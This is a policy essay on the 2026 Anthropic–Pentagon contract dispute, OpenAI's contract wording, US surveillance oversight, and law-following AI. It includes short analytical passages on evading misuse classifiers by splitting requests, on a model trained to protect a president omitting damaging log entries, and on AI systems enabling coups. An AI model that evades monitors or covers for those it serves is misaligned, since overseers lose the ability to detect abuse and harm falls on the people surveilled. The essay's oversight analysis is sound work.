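Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to using Claude for weapons because it was not yet reliable enough. Better models could eventually remove that objection, but they would strengthen the case against surveillance. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move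 to another supplier.

The dispute then came to a head within ten days:

- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.
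- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. It rested on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before.
- On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

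### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures later that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute in her case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, not a supplier who openly insists on contract terms.

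Most of the government's factual case had failed by then. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. The government relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

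This evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it also shows how weak the company's surveillance ban was. Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If an Army analyst had asked Claude to rank a city's residents by how likely they were to organise a protest, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. Nothing would have stopped the analyst unless Claude's training led it to refuse.

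Lin (2026) wrote in her March injunction that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other providers. In her August decision, she called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin also left open whether a company's choice of usage limits is itself protected speech. The First Amendment may therefore not protect the clause, even though it protected Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon. Suing the government would have been much harder if it had quietly let the contract lapse.

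The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war.

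The act covers, among other things, the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its operation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority read neither word as requiring a bad motive. To manipulate could mean to control skilfully, and to deny, to decline to grant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about covert saboteurs. She wrote that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

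Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce" limits that the department finds unreasonable. This would discourage companies from enforcing their limits, because a vendor with an effective ban on domestic surveillance would be more likely to be treated as a risk than one whose ban was only for show.

Neither dispute is over. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. After the August decision, ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) anticipated that the government would challenge it too. The August decision was still in effect when the Washington court ruled in September.

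Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It warned that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the judges had not decided. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors remains in force.

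### The wording of OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published extracts from the contract on 28 February and two further sentences on 2 March, after critics attacked the first version. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused, but adds limits.

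| | Text of 28 February | Addition of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden activity | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", including tracking and monitoring |
| Information covered | "private information" | includes purchased "personal or identifiable information" |
| State of mind | none specified | "intentionally"; "deliberate" |
| People protected | US persons | US persons and nationals |
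| Link to existing law | "as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |

The word "unconstrained" made the February text very weak, because nearly all government surveillance has some constraint. Even the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records operated under a court order and rules about searches. "Private information" excludes public posts, and arguably phone locations that anyone can buy. The "authorities" in the last row include the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, all of which allow a good deal of monitoring. The Army could have made a reasonable argument that this text allowed the protest ranking.

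The March sentences are much better. They drop "unconstrained" and explicitly include purchased data, which most American surveillance law does not restrict. On an ordinary reading, they forbid the ranking. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thought they seemed a significant improvement with regard to surveillance. Other critics focused on the wording that had not been removed.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, said the government could "drive a truck" through the word "intentionally". Incidental collection under Section 702 is the obvious precedent. An agency could ask OpenAI's system to look for foreign influence in a city's protests and receive a list of American organisers it had never intended to watch. The word "deliberate" has the same weakness. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued that OpenAI had in effect adopted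 the intelligence agencies' definitions of familiar words, which allow practices the words seem to forbid.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, also found gaps in the nouns. "Surveillance" could have its FISA meaning, which doesn't cover analysing data an agency has bought. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could imply watching someone over time, so a single question about who had visited a particular mosque might not count as either. Carson also noticed that the second sentence records what "the Department understands" the limit to mean instead of prohibiting the conduct, so a later secretary might claim to understand it differently.

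The most important ambiguity is in the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". It may mean only that the ban is compatible with the law, in which case the ban can prohibit more than the law does. Or it may mean that the system can do whatever the law permits, in which case the ban adds nothing. The government has an obvious reason to prefer the second reading, since Hegseth had demanded access to AI for "every LAWFUL purpose". But OpenAI could reasonably reply that the March text expressly covers purchased data, and that there would be little point in mentioning such data if the ban only repeated existing laws, which mostly let agencies buy it.

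OpenAI also reports that the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This could be the most useful limit, because it is easier to tell which agency is using a system than what the agency intends. However, OpenAI has not published a clause containing it. The February text has a paragraph on how the system may handle private information in "intelligence activities", so the parties evidently expected some intelligence work. The military services have their own intelligence units, and it is unclear whether the exclusion covers them. Another office could also run a search and send the results to the NSA.

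OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so loosening those laws later would not loosen the contract. The published text supports this for weapons, where it cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but it has no similar wording for surveillance. The year in "FISA Act of 1978" is when Congress passed the act, which it has amended many times since, and "applicable" law would normally mean whatever law applies when someone uses the system. This matters most for Executive Order 12333, because a president can change it alone. Representative Foushee's amendment freezes the Pentagon's privacy directive, which shows that similar wording would have been easy to draft for the contract.

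### Enforcement by the supplier

OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that the contract's wording is only one of several protections. It runs the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, and says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the software that screens how people use them, including classifiers that flag forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI argues that these protections make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and Lin's findings support the comparison, because Anthropic had no way to see or stop a violation.

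A classifier would easily catch a request for the protest ranking. It would have more trouble if an official made a thousand separate requests, each to summarise one person's public posts, and then combined the summaries in a spreadsheet. It also can't tell from a table of phone locations whether the agency bought the data or got a warrant for it. Staff with security clearances could ask, but the agency might not tell them the truth.

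The contract may restrict these tools too. Tillipman asked which term would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use, and the answer isn't clear from the published extracts. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman pointed out that government contractors usually have no such right, though OpenAI may have negotiated one. To use it, OpenAI would have to be confident that a court would agree with its interpretation of "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws", because a company that wrongly terminates a contract can owe damages.

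The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a further problem because OpenAI can block a request, and so fits the majority's meaning of "deny" better than Anthropic did. The Pentagon has agreed to OpenAI's controls, so calling them a security risk later should be awkward, but it had worked with Anthropic's limits for about two years before objecting to them.

### Who should decide what the government may do

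The best argument for contracts that allow any lawful use is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If one vendor may forbid lawful surveillance because it disapproves, another could forbid lawful deportations, and a third could refuse to help enforce civil rights law. The government would then face different rules for each product it bought. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

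There is also a practical case against letting suppliers control lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty this control creates when the military depends on the supplier. No commander would want to telephone a supplier during an attack, yet Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department, at a meeting in December 2025, to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines.

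Anthropic's side also has a good argument. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could profile the whole population from purchased data, and it never voted to let agencies do so. A company may reasonably decline to supply its product for that purpose. Its refusal does not overrule the government, which can buy from someone else or ask Congress for clearer powers. Drug companies have long set similar limits, as Pfizer did in 2016 when it restricted sales of its products to keep them out of lethal injections, although executions were lawful and states could look for other suppliers. A developer may also know better than its customer where its model fails.

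OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic's ban should not have interfered with the Pentagon's plans. But *The Atlantic* reported that the talks with Anthropic finally broke down because the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk data about Americans, which could include their movements and card purchases. The two accounts are compatible if the Pentagon doesn't count the analysis of lawfully obtained data as mass surveillance. In that case, an any-lawful-use clause would permit much of what Anthropic feared, and the government could still truthfully promise to obey the law.

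The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in choosing a supplier whose terms it likes, but it does much less to justify punishing a company for its terms, especially since Amodei had offered to help with the change of supplier. The argument is strongest when only one company can supply what the government needs, because a refusal would then block a lawful policy. The government did not behave as though it could easily do without Anthropic. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the NSA had reportedly begun using it.

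When there are several capable suppliers, one company's refusal does little to protect the public. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. A contractual ban works only if every supplier with a good enough model insists on it, and each has a commercial reason to give way first. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, which would reduce this pressure, but the protection would be only as strong as the wording of those terms. Senators Slotkin and Gillibrand have since introduced bills that would leave the decision to Congress instead.

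### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy from, drafted its own AI clause in March 2026. Under the draft, vendors would have to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and a system could not refuse a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The draft would also require the systems to be American and politically neutral, and forbid vendors to train their models on government data.

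This matters for a domestic-use ban because GSA's customers include agencies outside the Pentagon, such as Homeland Security and the IRS, which none of the Senate's military AI bills would bind. If Homeland Security asked for the protest ranking, a vendor could not refuse by citing its own policy against domestic surveillance. It would have to show that the ranking was illegal. The neutrality rule would not help much, since it governs the system's answers and not what officials do with them, so a neutral system could still compile a list of one party's donors.

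Under the draft, a vendor that programmed its system to refuse lawful mass surveillance would probably be in breach. The draft is more permissive of a system that refuses illegal orders, because the licence does not cover illegal purposes.

### When the government is its own supplier

A contract can restrain the government only while someone else supplies the AI. If the government had owned an AGI and run it on its own computers, Hegseth could have given his ultimatum to an official he could dismiss. That official could not have sought other customers, and would have had a much weaker case in court than a company whose revenue was at stake. No one could terminate the agreement or claim damages for a breach, because the government would have made the agreement with itself. Outside engineers would watch for misuse only if a law required the government to admit them.

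The government could gain most of the control that ownership would bring without owning anything. An order under the Defense Production Act might remove the contractual limits. Once a model runs on the government's own systems, the supplier may have little control over it, and Anthropic's only real power was to refuse the next contract.

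## Who checks, and what they can see

When the government runs an AI system on its own computers and no supplier can see how officials use it, other parts of the state have to catch any misuse. American surveillance law already gives that job to at least six kinds of overseer, most of whom learn what an agency has done from the agency itself.

### The overseers and their powers

| Body | What it sees, and who supplies it | What it can compel | What it can publish | Who can remove its leaders |
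|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance offices | Search logs, from their own agency | Answers from the agency's staff | Almost nothing directly | The agency's head |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all records of their agency | Documents, by subpoena | Reports, minus secrets | The president, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| FISA Court | Applications and violation notices, from the Justice Department | Explanations and changes, as a condition of approval | Opinions, once the executive declassifies them | Only Congress, by impeachment |
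| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records on counterterrorism | Nothing directly; it can ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders | Reports, minus secrets | The president, though members dispute this in court |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Briefings and reports, from the agencies | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Even secrets, though the full chamber decides if the president objects | Their own chamber |
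| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, with large gaps on intelligence | Some records, by lawsuit | Reports, minus secrets | Congress |

Inspectors general have the widest access inside the executive branch. But to protect national security information, the attorney general can stop the Justice Department's inspector general from investigating a matter, as long as Congress is told.

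The FISA Court is the only overseer here that can refuse to approve a programme, but it has no investigators. Since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers and technical experts, known as amici curiae (friends of the court), when a case raises a new question. They give the judge a view besides the government's, but they cannot appeal the ruling.

The Oversight Board has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. It can only study and advise, but its advice has mattered. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis, more than a year before an appeals court agreed. GAO is the weakest of the six on intelligence, because the law lets a president bar it from suing for intelligence records. Even outside intelligence, it has struggled to get records. It sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records about energy policy,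 lost, and did not appeal.

### One improper search, step by step

Suppose an FBI analyst searches messages collected under Section 702 for the organiser of a local protest, with no facts that connect her to a foreign power. The fullest public account of what happens next is DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). In outline:

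1. The FBI's system logs the search and the analyst's written reason for it.
2. Each week the FBI sends its logs to its own auditors, who try to finish checking them within a week, and to the Justice Department's National Security Division.
3. The division's lawyers email the analyst if the log leaves questions open. The 2024 reforms gave them 180 days to audit each search for an American.
4. If they find a violation, they consult the FBI's lawyers and then notify the FISA Court in writing.
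5. The attorney general includes the violation in a report that goes to Congress twice a year.
6. If violations form a pattern, the court may discuss them in its yearly opinion on the programme, which the government later declassifies.

The last step, informing the public, takes longest. The court issued its opinion on the FBI's searches for people arrested around the George Floyd protests of mid-2020 in April 2022, but the public couldn't read it until May 2023, almost three years after the protests and well past the next presidential election. The organiser would probably never find out she had been searched for, because the government has to tell people about this surveillance only when it uses the results against them in a legal proceeding.

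The process also depends on the analyst's honesty at the start. The division audits every search that the FBI labels as being for a US person, and only samples the rest. In one set of 10,667 searches with the other label, it found 64 that were really for Americans. Most such errors seem to be carelessness, but one employee had chosen the wrong label in order to see the results without writing a justification. (The FBI has since changed the system.)

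These reviewers are less independent of one another than they look. The National Security Division has no direct access to the FBI's search systems, so it works from the logs it receives. The inspector general relied on the division's findings and did not judge individual searches. The FBI's auditors received no logs from one of the bureau's two search systems until March 2025. When an FBI tool let staff filter stored messages without recording a query, no reviewer who relied on the query logs could see that filtering in them.

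Few violations lead to punishment. The FBI ruled on more than 800 violations between June 2023 and November 2024. It found negligence in six, and the six employees responsible lost access to the data until they had taken more training. The bureau referred one other employee for investigation of possible deliberate misconduct over searches about journalists.

Even this much checking can discourage legitimate searches. FBI witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues spoke of "FISA jail", and that some skipped searches they should have run because the paperwork wasn't worth it. Several worried that the bureau could miss a threat. The inspector general agreed that the FBI's auditors and the Justice Department were duplicating work, but still wanted several bodies to continue oversight because it had uncovered the earlier violations.

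### How the known abuses came to light

| Who exposed it | Abuse |
|---|---|
| The press, usually from a leak | The Army's files on civilians (1970), COINTELPRO (1971), Operation CHAOS (1974), Stellar Wind (2005), bulk collection of phone records (2013) |
| A congressional committee | SHAMROCK and MINARET (1975) |
| An inspector general | Errors in the Carter Page applications (2019) |
| Justice Department lawyers, who told the FISA Court | Unapproved phone numbers on the NSA's alert list (2009), FBI searches for protesters and donors (by 2022) |

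Internal checks have mostly caught staff who broke rules their superiors were willing to enforce. In 2013, for example, the NSA's inspector general told Congress of a dozen cases in the previous decade in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. But senior officials had approved the programmes in the first row. An internal auditor who knew of Stellar Wind would have heard that the president had authorised it and that government lawyers considered it legal.

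Those programmes became public because an insider leaked information or someone stole files. COINTELPRO was exposed after activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed the files to newspapers. The FBI ended COINTELPRO the next month. Congress generally investigated later, but it could then uncover much more than a reporter could, as the Church Committee did when it uncovered SHAMROCK.

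The table probably makes leaks look more important than they are, because internal corrections can stay secret. Justice Department lawyers forced changes to Stellar Wind in 2004, for instance, and nobody outside government knew for more than a year. Even so, cases in which an internal office exposed a large surveillance programme that the White House wanted to keep are hard to find. A state AGI would probably make leaks rarer, because fewer people would know what the agency was doing.

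### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began a study of how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so committee staff had to read them in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied. The two sides agreed that the CIA would stay out of the staff's part of the network. In 2010 the staff noticed that hundreds of documents they had already received were gone; CIA personnel had removed them.

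The staff also found an internal CIA review of the same files, which supported some of their harshest conclusions. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the staff's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, made the search public in a Senate speech that March. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July, the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, and that the agency had relied on inaccurate information when it sent the Justice Department a criminal referral about the staff. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department charged nobody, and a panel that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline.

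The CIA had a reason to investigate, because a secret document had apparently reached people it was not meant for. But even though the committee oversaw the CIA, with subpoena power and control over the agency's budget, the CIA could read the committee staff's work because it ran the computers they used.

### What has changed since January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that Congress requires. He did not dismiss the Justice Department's inspector general. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a group of new oversight officials, several of whom took over agencies that the administration had shrunk or otherwise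 weakened, according to *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026).

Trump removed the Oversight Board's three Democrats in the same week as the inspectors general. On 21 January the White House told two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their seats (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). They refused, and the three removals left the Board with one member (Hendrix 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). It needs three for a quorum, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group.

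In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security told nearly all of the roughly 150 employees of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties that they would lose their jobs. The office investigated complaints about the department, including some about surveillance. Officials said the office had got in the way of immigration enforcement. After civil-rights groups sued, the department said the office still existed and would perform its legally required duties.

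The FBI's audit office has also lost standing. Attorney General William Barr ordered its creation in 2020 after repeated surveillance violations, with an assistant director in charge. It has always been short of staff, with more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told employees that the office would join the Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. The Independent reported in May that the FBI had closed the office, but in October the DOJ Office of the Inspector General said it was still auditing searches under an acting chief while the reorganisation awaited approval. The Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. ODNI, which shares responsibility for checking compliance with Section 702, repeatedly cut staff under Bill Pulte (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s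 next intelligence director*).

### Whether a president may dismiss the overseers

The administration argues that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses executive power, because Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a president and everyone else who uses it does so on the president's behalf. After one ruling, the White House said he may remove "personnel who exercise his executive authority" (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). One democratic argument for this is that voters can punish a president for a bad official but cannot remove a board member who serves a fixed term.

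On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted most of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, and overruled a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The day after *Slaughter*, the justices refused to review a decision that upheld the firing of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which matters for oversight because it hears appeals from federal whistleblowers (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

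The Oversight Board's case may depend on a narrower question, because the statute that created the Board doesn't mention removal. Judge Reggie Walton, who had criticised the NSA's phone searches while on the FISA Court, ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025. He reasoned that the Board's purpose implied protection from removal, and wrote that members a president could fire freely would be "beholden to the very authority" they are supposed to watch (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The Justice Department answered that Congress had rewritten the Board's statute in 2007 and was unlikely to have added such a protection without saying so (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order because it thought the government would probably win.

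The appeal then remained pending until *Slaughter* was decided. In mid-November 2026, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the court to side with the members, and a D.C. Circuit panel was considering what *Slaughter* means for removals at two small boards (Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). A ruling for the members would now come too late to reinstate Felten, who could have served until January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs to 2028, but he and the one member who kept her seat in 2025 would still be one short of a quorum.

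Congress could explicitly protect the Board's members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate "against private parties". The Board doesn't regulate, prosecute or judge anyone, which is a reasonable argument for treating it differently, though the Court described the president's power so broadly that it might reject this argument. The service also suggests that Congress could limit presidential control of agencies by requiring a quorum before they act. That might work for a regulator, but it gives the president more control over a watchdog, since dismissing three members was enough to stop the Board from issuing reports. A better rule would let any single member investigate and publish.

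Overseers who work for Congress are more secure legally. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, but GAO does not execute the laws when it inspects an agency and reports what it found. Ordinary auditors inside the executive branch also keep some civil-service protection for now. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the claim that Article II lets the administration ignore civil-service law, saying this would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). Higher courts may disagree with Furman, because *Slaughter* left open how far a president's power extends below the heads of agencies.

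### Overseeing a state AGI

In July 2003, after a briefing on Stellar Wind surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he could not evaluate the programme. He was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting anyone who was. The programme continued after his letter. A legislator briefed on a state AGI would be in a worse position, since they might have to judge whether a change in training had made the system more likely to profile the president's critics if asked.

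Overseers would therefore need engineers of their own, with security clearances and a legal right to attend. They have few such engineers now. Felten was a computer scientist, and his removal took that expertise from the Board. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. Forethought proposes reviving that office, bringing more technical experts into Congress through fellowships, and giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security. It also wants whistleblowers in secret programmes to be able to report to Congress, which would help most when only a few people know what the system is doing.

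Those engineers would also need to read the system's usage records directly, not rely on a weekly extract from the agency. According to Forethought, government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data from government use, so the agency may hold the only copy. Forethought suggests designating such logs as federal records, which would make it a crime to destroy them deliberately. A statute could go further and require the system to send a complete copy to a body outside the executive branch as it writes the logs. The intelligence agencies would object that the copy would reveal everything they are investigating and be a valuable target for foreign spies. This objection is serious, and it is a reason to keep the copy in a secure room at the Capitol and limit who can enter, as Congress already does with other secrets.

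The overseers would also need AI to help them read the logs. If the project supplied it, the executive might be able to see every question the committee asked, much as the CIA could see the Senate staff's files. Running a copy of the project's model on Congress's own computers would prevent that, but if the builders had trained the model to protect the president, the copy would do the same and might leave the worst entries out of its summary. A model from a different developer would be safer. It would probably be less capable, but comparing an official's stated reason with the case file takes much less skill than running the investigation. If the government merged all the leading developers into one national project, Congress would have nobody else to buy from, so it would have to secure an independent model before agreeing to the merger.

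## Building the limits into the AI system

Overseers usually learn of an abuse after it has happened, but people who receive an unlawful order can stop it sooner by refusing. An AGI that replaced those people would be a dependable check only if its builders had trained it to refuse such orders.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to lift martial law. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon had told him by phone to "drag out the people inside", according to The Korea Times (2025). Yoon also tried to track judges and politicians (ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*).

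*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers obstructed the imposition of martial law. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace, refused three times to let the troops' helicopters through because nobody would clearly state their purpose. The delay of about 40 minutes gave lawmakers time to reach the National Assembly and vote to end martial law. At the military's counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. A lawyer at the Army's 1st Corps reported that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other units did.

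Some of those who resisted had also helped, including the police chief, Cho Ji-ho. He received a list of politicians, journalists and judges to locate, and Won reports that he did not cooperate. He testified that he had felt "this is not right" about an order to arrest lawmakers and had decided not to carry it out (Financial News 2025). But he had sent police to the Assembly, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison (Just Security).

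Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became known for telling his troops not to cross the bridge that led to the Assembly. In August 2026 special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection, although an earlier special prosecutor had judged that he responded passively or refused (Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). Investigators had evidence that he told units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons (Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*). He may have given that order because he wanted nobody shot or because he was preparing to drag lawmakers out.

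The defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders (Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025)). Other officers obeyed, and in September 2026 a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)).

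An AGI with access to phone locations could have found everyone on the police chief's list within seconds, whatever he thought of the order. Resistance was likely among the Korean officers because they held separate posts and judged for themselves. Copies of one model in all those posts would probably have responded to the order in the same way.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's study of coups, argues in an interview (Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that someone plotting a coup might need the loyalty of only 10 percent of the military's AI systems if the other 90 percent stayed inactive during a constitutional crisis. Training AI systems to stand aside when the law is in dispute could therefore help a coup succeed.

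### Law-following AI

Law-following AI is the most developed substitute for a reluctant official. It would refuse illegal orders, even from its legitimate operator, and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. Human officials have their own reasons to obey the law, such as fear of prison or a lawsuit, but an AI system has none unless its designers supply a substitute.

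O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of a prison warden who punishes an inmate by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, so that he loses some of his sight. The inmate can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system did the same, the inmate might have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a "person" under the civil rights statute, the medical staff didn't know the note was forged, and the state may be immune. They therefore want the government to test its AI agents before deployment and use only those that reach a minimum score for obeying the law.

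One proposal is to start by requiring AI systems to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, because requiring obedience to every law might be too burdensome. But many limits on domestic surveillance and electioneering are in neither category. The Privacy Act's ban on records of political activity is mostly a civil rule, and the ban on influencing American politics through covert action is partly in an executive order. A domestic-use ban would need to name such rules explicitly.

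The system also has to estimate whether an act is illegal. It could interpret the law itself, but it might then act on a reading that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule. Given a 70 percent chance that a court would find a search unlawful, a system set to refuse above 50 percent would refuse, while one set to refuse above 90 percent would go ahead. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the choice could matter more than the wording of the law.

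O'Keefe and colleagues would also bar the system from including in its prediction the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. The harder problem is that courts are unlikely ever to consider many of the rules for the executive branch, so the system may have few rulings to predict from. This is common in surveillance because people rarely learn that an agency has watched them.

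AI systems can do much of the legal reasoning required. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no higher than a B in 2022, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Exams are more clear-cut than real disputes, however. The proceedings also note that even briefs from the largest law firms often contain errors, and that judges' opinions often omit part of the reasoning behind a decision.

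Some laws are also a poor fit for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, and that an act can be harmless when people do it but harmful when AI does it at great speed and scale. Both problems affect a domestic-use ban. The Hatch Act depends on an official's purpose, which the official may not tell the system. And unless Congress forbade it, a system that follows the law could read everyone's public posts.

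### What the developers' own documents require

A model specification, a document that states how an AI system should behave and that the developer uses in training, can go further than the law. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, though this rule is meant for flagrant cases. In less extreme cases, Claude is to consider whether those who hold power gained it by a fair process, remain subject to real checks, and act openly. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and includes freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh.

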